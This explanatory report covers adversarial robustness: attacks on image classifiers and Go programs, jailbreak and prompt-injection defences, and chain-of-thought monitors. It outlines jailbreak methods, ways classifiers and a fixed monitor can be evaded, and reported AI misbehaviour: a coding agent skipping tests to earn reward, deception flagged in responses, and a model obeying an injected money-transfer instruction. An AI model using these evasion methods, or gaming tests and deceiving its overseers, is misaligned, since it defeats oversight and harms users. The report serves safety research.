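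Both the ceiling and the human figure are uncertain. The ceiling is an extrapolation from one family of networks across about nine orders of magnitude of compute, and a better training method could move it. The human figure comes from three people who worked on the project, looking at pictures designed to fool a network rather than people. The finding that some pictures are invalid is more solid, because anyone can look at them, and it means that a perfect score on this benchmark is neither possible nor desirable. Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which leaves the same gap of about 17 points.

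Increasing a model's size improves its resistance to ordinary disturbances more than its resistance to deliberate attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that models' failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. That average covers random noise, masked areas, image corruptions and similar tests, most of which do not appear to involve a search for the worst possible input. A developer who saw only this result could easily overestimate how much scale helps against deliberate attacks.

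Adversarial examples may be hard to eliminate for a geometric reason. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) collected pictures that a network confidently assigned to one class and measured how many independent directions they varied in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was 10 to 20, depending on the measure. If the pictures a network confidently calls "cat" spread through nearly the whole space of possible pictures, every photograph of a dog lies close to one of them, and a small change is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, the pictures confidently assigned to a class varied in fewer directions when the network was more robust, but even the best networks were far from the figure for photographs. This is a correlation,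 and the comparison with photographs may exaggerate the gap, since people also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures that the photographs leave out. If the explanation is right, adversarial training has been slowly reducing a very large mismatch between the networks' classes and people's.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested more directly whether robust classifiers categorize images as people do. They generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four classifiers used matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The design guarantees an average near 50%, because when two classifiers give opposite answers,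 exactly one agrees with the person. But none of the four matched people's choices notably more often than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Even a classifier that withstands the permitted changes can therefore differ from people in which images it labels a lion and which a golden retriever.

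### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers might be fragile because they are not good enough yet. The board game Go offers a test of this idea, since KataGo, the strongest freely available program, plays far better than any human. It learnt by playing against itself, which resembles adversarial training because each side learns to beat the other. Idealised versions of this process provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

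In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacking program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but could not read its weights. Training the first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computation on one graphics chip), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead before moving. It did so by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

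Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched version of KataGo and got a different attack. The new attacker led KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14% of KataGo's training compute. A later estimate from the same research group was 10%.

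KataGo normally examines many possible continuations before each move, and Go researchers measure this search in "visits". At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of games to the ring attack. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs easily beat the attacking program. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learnt its strategy and used it without computer assistance to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

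### Three defences and how they fell

KataGo's designers had not considered attacks of this kind, so a dedicated defence might have done better. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three such defences.

KataGo's developer had already begun one defence in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Tseng and colleagues built a second defence by training KataGo against an attacker, then training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. They also trained a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a network design that relies less on local patterns than KataGo's, in case KataGo's design was causing the vulnerability.

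All three defended programs could beat the original attacker nearly every time. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each. The table's last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defended program's.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, practice positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
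| KataGo, December 2023, practice positions | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The vision transformer's seemingly favourable figure does not show that the defence worked. Tseng and colleagues had trained that program for only 563 GPU-days, and most of the attacker's compute was spent training the original attacker they started with.

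Nearly all the new attacks were variations on the ring. The differences between them are subtle to a human player, and an amateur could still stop them virtually every time. The defended programs had learnt to handle only the rings used in their training. The one attack of a different kind got the December 2023 program to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing.

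The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, so more search could sometimes help the program detect the trap. Attackers also needed more training compute. The one that beat KataGo in May 2024 had used 3,671 GPU-days, including the training of the attackers it was built on, compared with 2,223 for the original. But KataGo's training compute had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the attacker still used only about a tenth as much as the program it defeated.

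In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much compute as teaching KataGo to resist them. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against the defended one at equal search. Tseng and colleagues still think a full defence may be possible with a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, or with training methods that pit a program against many different opponents instead of copies of itself.

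### Average skill and worst-case behaviour

A Go program's rating measures how well it does against opponents who are trying to play well. An attacker does not have to play well, and can steer the game into positions that two strong players would never produce. KataGo had little practice in such positions because it had learnt by playing against itself, and more self-play made it stronger on average without filling the gap. Similarly, the accuracy of image classifiers on ordinary photographs passed 99% while their accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

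This evidence undermines the argument that systems will become robust as a by-product of becoming more capable, but it does not show that robustness is unattainable. Human Go players are much weaker than KataGo, yet they do not fall for the ring attack. Certified methods also show that some narrow guarantees can hold against any attacker.

Go programs should be easier to defend than language models in one respect, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and everyone agrees on who won. A language model's user can type anything, and there is no agreed set S of small changes that preserve a sentence's meaning, so neither the training objective nor the certified radius transfers directly to jailbreaks. However, Wang's attackers could practise against a frozen copy indefinitely, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and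 update its defences. That protection disappears when the model's weights are public, or when an attack developed on one model also works on another, as the ring attack did. Without further training, the original attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program.

The Go results apply most closely to monitors. A monitor is also a trained network, and developers often leave it unchanged while the system it watches continues to train. If training rewards an agent for results that the monitor does not flag, the agent is in much the same position as Wang's attacker, with thousands of attempts against a fixed opponent. Using a monitor more capable than the agent would not be enough to prevent this, because KataGo was a far better player than the program that beat it.

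## Making language models resist jailbreaks and injected instructions

Attackers can write anything to a language model, so developers cannot prepare for every attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers then find others. It also quotes Nicholas Carlini on research into adversarial examples: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Some companies have since made their models much harder to attack by using two layers of defence.

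### Two layers of defence

The first layer of defence is the model itself. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and some also use adversarial training. They counter prompt injection by teaching the model to rank instructions by source, so that it follows an instruction from its user but ignores one in a web page the user asked it to summarise. OpenAI calls its version of this training Instruction Hierarchy, and describes resistance to injection as "a hard, open problem".

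The second layer consists of separate classifiers that screen what the model reads and writes. An input classifier can block a request before the model answers it, and an output classifier can stop an answer partway through. Developers can retrain a classifier without changing the model. Classifiers are better suited to stopping jailbreaks than injections, because an injection's text can look harmless. For example, "Forward this invoice to the address below" is an ordinary request when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email.

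Some jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in fiction or role-play, and some build up to it over many messages. Others disguise the request, split it into innocent-looking parts, or fill the prompt with examples of a model complying. Still others use strings of apparent gibberish that a computer has found by trial and error.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful requests in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because a person with no training who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and cannot tell which ones are wrong. If an attack gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, and a process has ten independent steps, the attacker gets detailed answers to all ten only about 0.6% of the time. A defence that leaks some harmful information can therefore still prevent most of the harm,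 provided nobody finds one approach that works every time.

### Larger models, more training and stronger attacks

Larger models might resist attacks better simply because they understand more. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by separately varying model size, adversarial training compute and attack compute.

Howe and colleagues mostly used language models as classifiers, because a classifier's mistakes are easy to count. Two of the six classification tasks were everyday ones, spotting spam and deciding whether a film review was positive. Two more used people's judgements of which chatbot replies were more helpful or more harmless. The last two were artificial tasks, checking whether two passwords matched and whether the first word of a prompt was longer than the second. A seventh task tested whether a chatbot refused harmful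 questions, with another model judging its replies. The researchers attacked only examples that the model had handled correctly beforehand, to avoid mistaking a lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

The models came from two families, Pythia and the more modern Qwen2.5. Pythia is a set of ten models built in the same way from the same public data, and the classifiers made from them had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. The team used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. All three attacks added a short string to the prompt. One used random strings, one used the model's weights to search for a damaging string, and one searched without access to the weights.

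Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack that used the weights succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. For the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size helped somewhat on two tasks and had no clear benefit on the other two. Larger Qwen2.5 chatbots refused harmful questions more reliably under attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training those chatbots had already received.

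Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, the team generated 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some normal. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on normal inputs usually held steady or improved, unlike in robust image classifiers, which lose accuracy. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required more.

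Real attackers will not limit themselves to the attacks used in training. Models of every size that were trained against the strongest of the three attacks also resisted the weaker search attack. When the team moved the attacking string from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while some smaller ones stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. Larger size therefore helped only when the attack was fairly similar to the one used in training.

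More attack compute steadily raised the success rate against both undefended and adversarially trained models. But even a little adversarial training made attacks harder. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's original training compute on each input succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

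### Who gains when both sides spend more?

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues fixed the attacker's success rate at 2%. They then measured how much compute the attacker needed to reach that rate after the defender had spent a given amount on adversarial training. They plotted one against the other with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a graph corresponds to

A = k × D^s

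where D is the defender's compute, A is the compute the attacker needs, s is the slope of the line and k sets its height. If s is 1, doubling the defender's spending doubles the attacker's costs, and neither side gains when both double. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied, so the attacker gains.

Suppose s is 0.6. Each time the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs only 1.5 times as much as before. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute, but the attacker needs only 64 times as much. An attacker whose compute has also grown 1,024-fold then has 16 times what it needs. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

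However, the lines for larger models lay further in the defender's favour. One likely reason is that all these attacks run the target model repeatedly, which takes more compute when the model is larger. Howe and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. A defender who keeps moving to larger models and adversarially trains each one could therefore win in the long run, even though a defender who stays at one size falls behind.

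That projection is a reason to keep measuring, but it isn't solid enough to rely on. It is based on a graph of one model family doing one task, spam detection, and the largest model tested is small by current standards. The team also attacked each input separately, so the attacker had to repeat the search every time, whereas someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse or share it. The projection also assumes that attack methods stay the same, but a better method could reduce the compute an attacker needs. Defenders also have options that the study didn't test. Howe and colleagues point out that they tested only one fairly inefficient kind of adversarial training, and that companies combine several defences.

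### Giving the model more time to reason

Defenders can also use compute when the model answers instead of when it trains. Zaremba and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer while under attack. They did not adversarially train the models for these tasks or tell them about the attacks. Extra reasoning also tends to improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks, while many other defences reduce it.

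In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another test, the model had to answer a question from a web page that contained injected instructions to output a certain word. The attacks usually succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. The model needed more reasoning to defeat stronger attacks.

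On requests for harmful information, however, an automated attacker that could revise its wording up to 25 times kept succeeding within a few attempts, no matter how long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the model. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent and asked for general information that the model's rules allowed, and the grader still counted the answer as harmful. That may be a fair defence of the model, but the attacker still got information relevant to the original request.

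Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11 attempts to get the model to break a rule at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. Extra reasoning clearly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the three middle levels all took about 16 attempts and the team collected only 20 successful attacks per level.

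Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to behave safely under attack: it must distinguish instructions from data, clear rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. Extra reasoning helps only with applying the rules, which is why it worked well in the arithmetic tests, where the rule was clear, and poorly on harmful requests, where even people disagree about what counts as a violation.

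In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern in other models, along with a new problem. They tested 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, varying the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Longer reasoning made little difference against harmful requests.

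Those figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning text itself for harmful content, longer reasoning made the models less robust. For one 14-billion-weight model, robustness to injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple probability argument. If every token has at least a chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a text of L tokens reveals something is at least

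1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A stolen password is harmful wherever it appears, but an injected instruction may do no harm if the model considers it and then rejects it.

Many companies hide the reasoning from users, which removes most of this risk. But Wu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal hidden reasoning, and that a model using tools while it reasons can do harm before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues also identified attacks that make a model reason less, though a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

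Extra reasoning probably works best when added to adversarial training rather than replacing it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it adds more robustness to models that are already robust. The paper's explanation is that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble something in the model's training data, and adversarial training makes more attacks familiar. A company also pays for adversarial training only once per model, but it pays for extra reasoning on every request it defends this way, and nearly all of those requests are harmless.

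### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Because neither training nor reasoning reliably stops people from extracting dangerous knowledge, Anthropic added classifiers. Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers. Software translates and rewords them and adds known kinds of jailbreak. The team trains two classifiers on the results, one for inputs and one for outputs. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token and stops it if the score gets too high.

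To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for a successful one. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got answers to all ten with a single approach. The best reports exploited the automatic grader more than the classifiers, for example by producing answers so long that they scored points for their length. One apparent success was due to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had been triggered.

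The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and better training data. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, with a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, the human testers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this version with the low refusal rate.

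Sharma and colleagues also compared refusal training with classifiers on a sample of the testers' prompts. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier lowered the figure to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Nearly all the protection against these attackers therefore came from the classifiers. The comparison may understate what refusal training does against cruder attacks, because the testers had written their prompts to get past classifiers, often by changing the meaning of the question.

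A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two weaknesses in the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model answer in disguised terms that a classifier could not understand from the output alone. These attacks also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance even less. A more capable model may also remain dangerous even after an attack has halved its score.

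Their main remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the request that led to it. This takes more compute, so they had a classifier that needs less compute check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reuses activations the guarded model has already computed. The table shows how each system did against human testers. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

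| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Compute cost compared with first generation | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

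The savings are large and well supported. The final version adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with roughly a quarter for the first generation. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. A single vulnerability in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the first generation's rate. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

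No paid tester found an attack that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and much effort. Thousands of hours of testing can therefore miss attacks that a few outside experts will find.

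### The record in deployed systems

AISI has attacked the safeguards of leading companies' models since 2023 and measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, between two systems released six months apart. AISI credits the general progress in safeguards to extra layers of defence, including new safety training at OpenAI and constitutional classifiers at Anthropic. It still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025, and those jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

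The fortyfold figure compares only two systems, and both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI broke the first system quickly because a public attack still worked on it, but had to develop a new attack for the second. Much of the gain may therefore have come from fixing known vulnerabilities. Seven hours of expert work is also not much for a well-organised group, although AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

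Davies (2025), who leads AISI's attack team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI needed about 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off its classifiers, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

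More recent results are similarly mixed. In May 2026 The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Two months later FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, though an attacker with a larger budget might still succeed.

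### OpenAI's automated attacker and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has put unusual effort into the first layer, the model's own training. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built only to attack other models. GPT-Red learnt by playing against a varied group of defending models, earning rewards for successful prompt injections while the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI used an amount of compute comparable to some of its largest training runs of this kind. GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases in a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers.

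OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections after training. One type of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time on the new model. The new model may still be vulnerable to new attackers, as KataGo was after it learnt to beat the attackers used in its training. GPT-Red's training was more varied, since it faced many different defenders, but the 0.05% figure still measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data.

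OpenAI's tests of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, partly address this problem. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker not used in training. A second set of tests used attackers that could adapt over several messages, and these also differed from the ones used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both sets of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

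The fixed tests exaggerate the improvement somewhat, because attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier models, and such prompts will work less well on new ones. But OpenAI tested Astra without the classifiers that protect it in use, so these scores understate how hard it is to attack in use.

In OpenAI's own tests, the share of injections hidden in outside material that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting failures by a factor of about 18. The security company Gray Swan measured a smaller gain. Using 1,810 attacks from public competitions, it estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold reduction.

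Part of the gap between Astra's two scores comes from counting repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 15 attempts will succeed about 3% of the time. The rest presumably comes from harder attacks or a few weak spots where injections work unusually often. For an agent that reads thousands of web pages and emails, the score for repeated attempts is more relevant, because an attacker can easily leave instructions in many places.

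Astra is also more dangerous when an attack succeeds. It is the first model that OpenAI rates as reaching its Critical level of cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore restricts access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. It expects these safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. Although Astra resists outside attacks better than its predecessor, it is also harder to monitor.

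### Scale or deliberate safety work?

Comparisons between models suggest that capability alone explains little of the improvement. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to a collection of attacks and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. On the leaderboard, cost differed more than a hundredfold among four models near the frontier. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

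Such comparisons mix companies that put very different amounts of effort into safety, which could hide a real benefit from capability. Howe and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing models of different sizes built in the same way, and they still found no reliable benefit from size without safety training. With safety training, larger models learnt from fewer attacks and coped better with slightly unfamiliar ones. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers also caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. Scale therefore seems to make safety work more productive without removing the need for it.

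OpenAI credits Astra's gains to new robustness training, but it changed the model at the same time and has not published results for a version of Astra without the new training. Nobody can yet say how much each change contributed. GPT-Red came out of deliberate safety work, but it also depends on scale, because a weaker model could not have found such effective attacks.

More capable AI helps attackers in the same way. AISI's team already uses software that sends thousands of prompts automatically, according to The Star. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself, but others could train something similar as compute gets cheaper.

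A model can also become more capable than the classifiers that filter it, which companies keep small because they run on every request. AISI warns that an attacker could talk to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker classifier doesn't understand, which would make the more capable model easier to misuse. Developers can narrow this gap by training classifiers from newer models, as Anthropic has done, or by reading the guarded model's own activations. Either way, they have to update the classifier when they replace the model.

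Even excellent safeguards on the leading models would provide only temporary protection against misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so models with weaker safeguards, or none, eventually reach the same level. AISI calls the time defenders have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available an "adaptation buffer". In late 2025, it estimated that models with public weights lagged closed models by four to eight months, which leaves little time to prepare.

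## Monitoring a model through its written reasoning

Jailbreak filters check a model's inputs and outputs. A reasoning monitor also checks the chain of thought the model writes in between. Its main purpose is to detect when the model cheats, deceives a user or ignores its instructions, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

### How a reasoning monitor works

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a simple monitor that watched a model during training. The model learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), earning a reward for completing coding tasks. In each task, it had to make a partly finished program pass its automatic tests. It alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, such as viewing or editing a file. Sometimes it passed the tests without finishing the program, for example by getting the software to skip them.

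The monitor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI gave a simple prompt. It read the agent's reasoning, actions and final output, and judged whether the agent had tried to get around the tests. This was often easy, because the agent wrote things like "Let's hack". During training the agent discovered two tricks that worked in nearly every task, and OpenAI's staff noticed both and fixed the bugs that made them possible. A second monitor that read only the agent's actions caught far fewer cases of cheating, and almost none that the first had missed.

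A yes-or-no answer is enough to count cheating in a training run, but a company running many agents also needs to know which cases its staff should read. In its system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI describes a monitor for its internal coding agents. The monitor assigns a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4, and staff mainly review 3s and 4s. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that it had labelled severity 3, and the monitor rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. For 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%.

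The monitor is much worse at rating misbehaviour that its instructions do not describe. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the instructions, the monitor still gave 95% of severity-3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Staff who read only 3s and 4s would therefore miss most cases of a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI is developing extra stages that pass unusual low-severity cases up for review.

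How readily a monitor should flag an action depends on whether a flag blocks the action, replaces it with a safer one or sends the case to a person. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag only makes the agent try again, which has little downside.

Companies also use a monitor's flags to estimate how often a model misbehaves. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a reasoning monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from an earlier model, o3, and 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version. On a set of labelled conversations, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. If it also catches 84% in ordinary use, at most 2.5% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive. Deception is probably rarer in ordinary use than in the labelled set, which would make more of the flags false,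 so the true share could be well below 2.5%.

A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running at the time.

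### Why written reasoning is informative

When someone asks an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, it writes its reasoning under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its answer. Developers of reasoning models usually reward only the final result, so the model loses no reward for writing down an intention in its reasoning that would be penalized in its answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to reveal what it is doing. The first is that models need written reasoning for hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information in one direction through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. So when a task requires a long enough chain of steps, each depending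 on the one before, the model has to write down intermediate results, as a person does in long multiplication.

Written reasoning helps a monitor only if the text is readable. A model could in principle give words private meanings, but it tends to use them in the ordinary way because it learns from a vast amount of human writing. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's servers, probably require a lot of planning, and some of that planning should appear in the text, though the incriminating part might be missing. Other dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once companies routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

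The other reason is that models often write down what they are doing out of habit, even when they could do the task without it. One model that obeyed an injected instruction wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A habit is less dependable than a need, since a model may lose it if training rewards shorter reasoning, or override it if the model learns that someone is reading its reasoning. It is unclear how much of reasoning monitors' success so far comes from need and how much from habit.

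A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, patient records with 22 details each and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. They then removed one detail at a time and compared how often the model was right with and without it. If including a detail raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, for example, that detail must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

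By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never used either detail. Further tests suggested that these details mostly affected the reasoning as it went along, rather than at the end.

Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes monitorable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. A patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without taking up any reasoning steps, but a model probably can't plan to disable a security system without spending steps on the plan. This is still a hypothesis, and they studied harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion weights. But their results are a good reason to trust a reasoning monitor more when it looks for elaborate plans than when it looks for biases.

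### Monitorability and faithfulness

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways reasoning can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. A model may reach an answer first and justify it afterwards. It may use the extra tokens for computation while the words themselves mean little. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

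Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful, as long as a monitor can get the information it needs from it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its written reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it. Conversely, perfectly faithful reasoning is useless to a monitor that can't interpret it.

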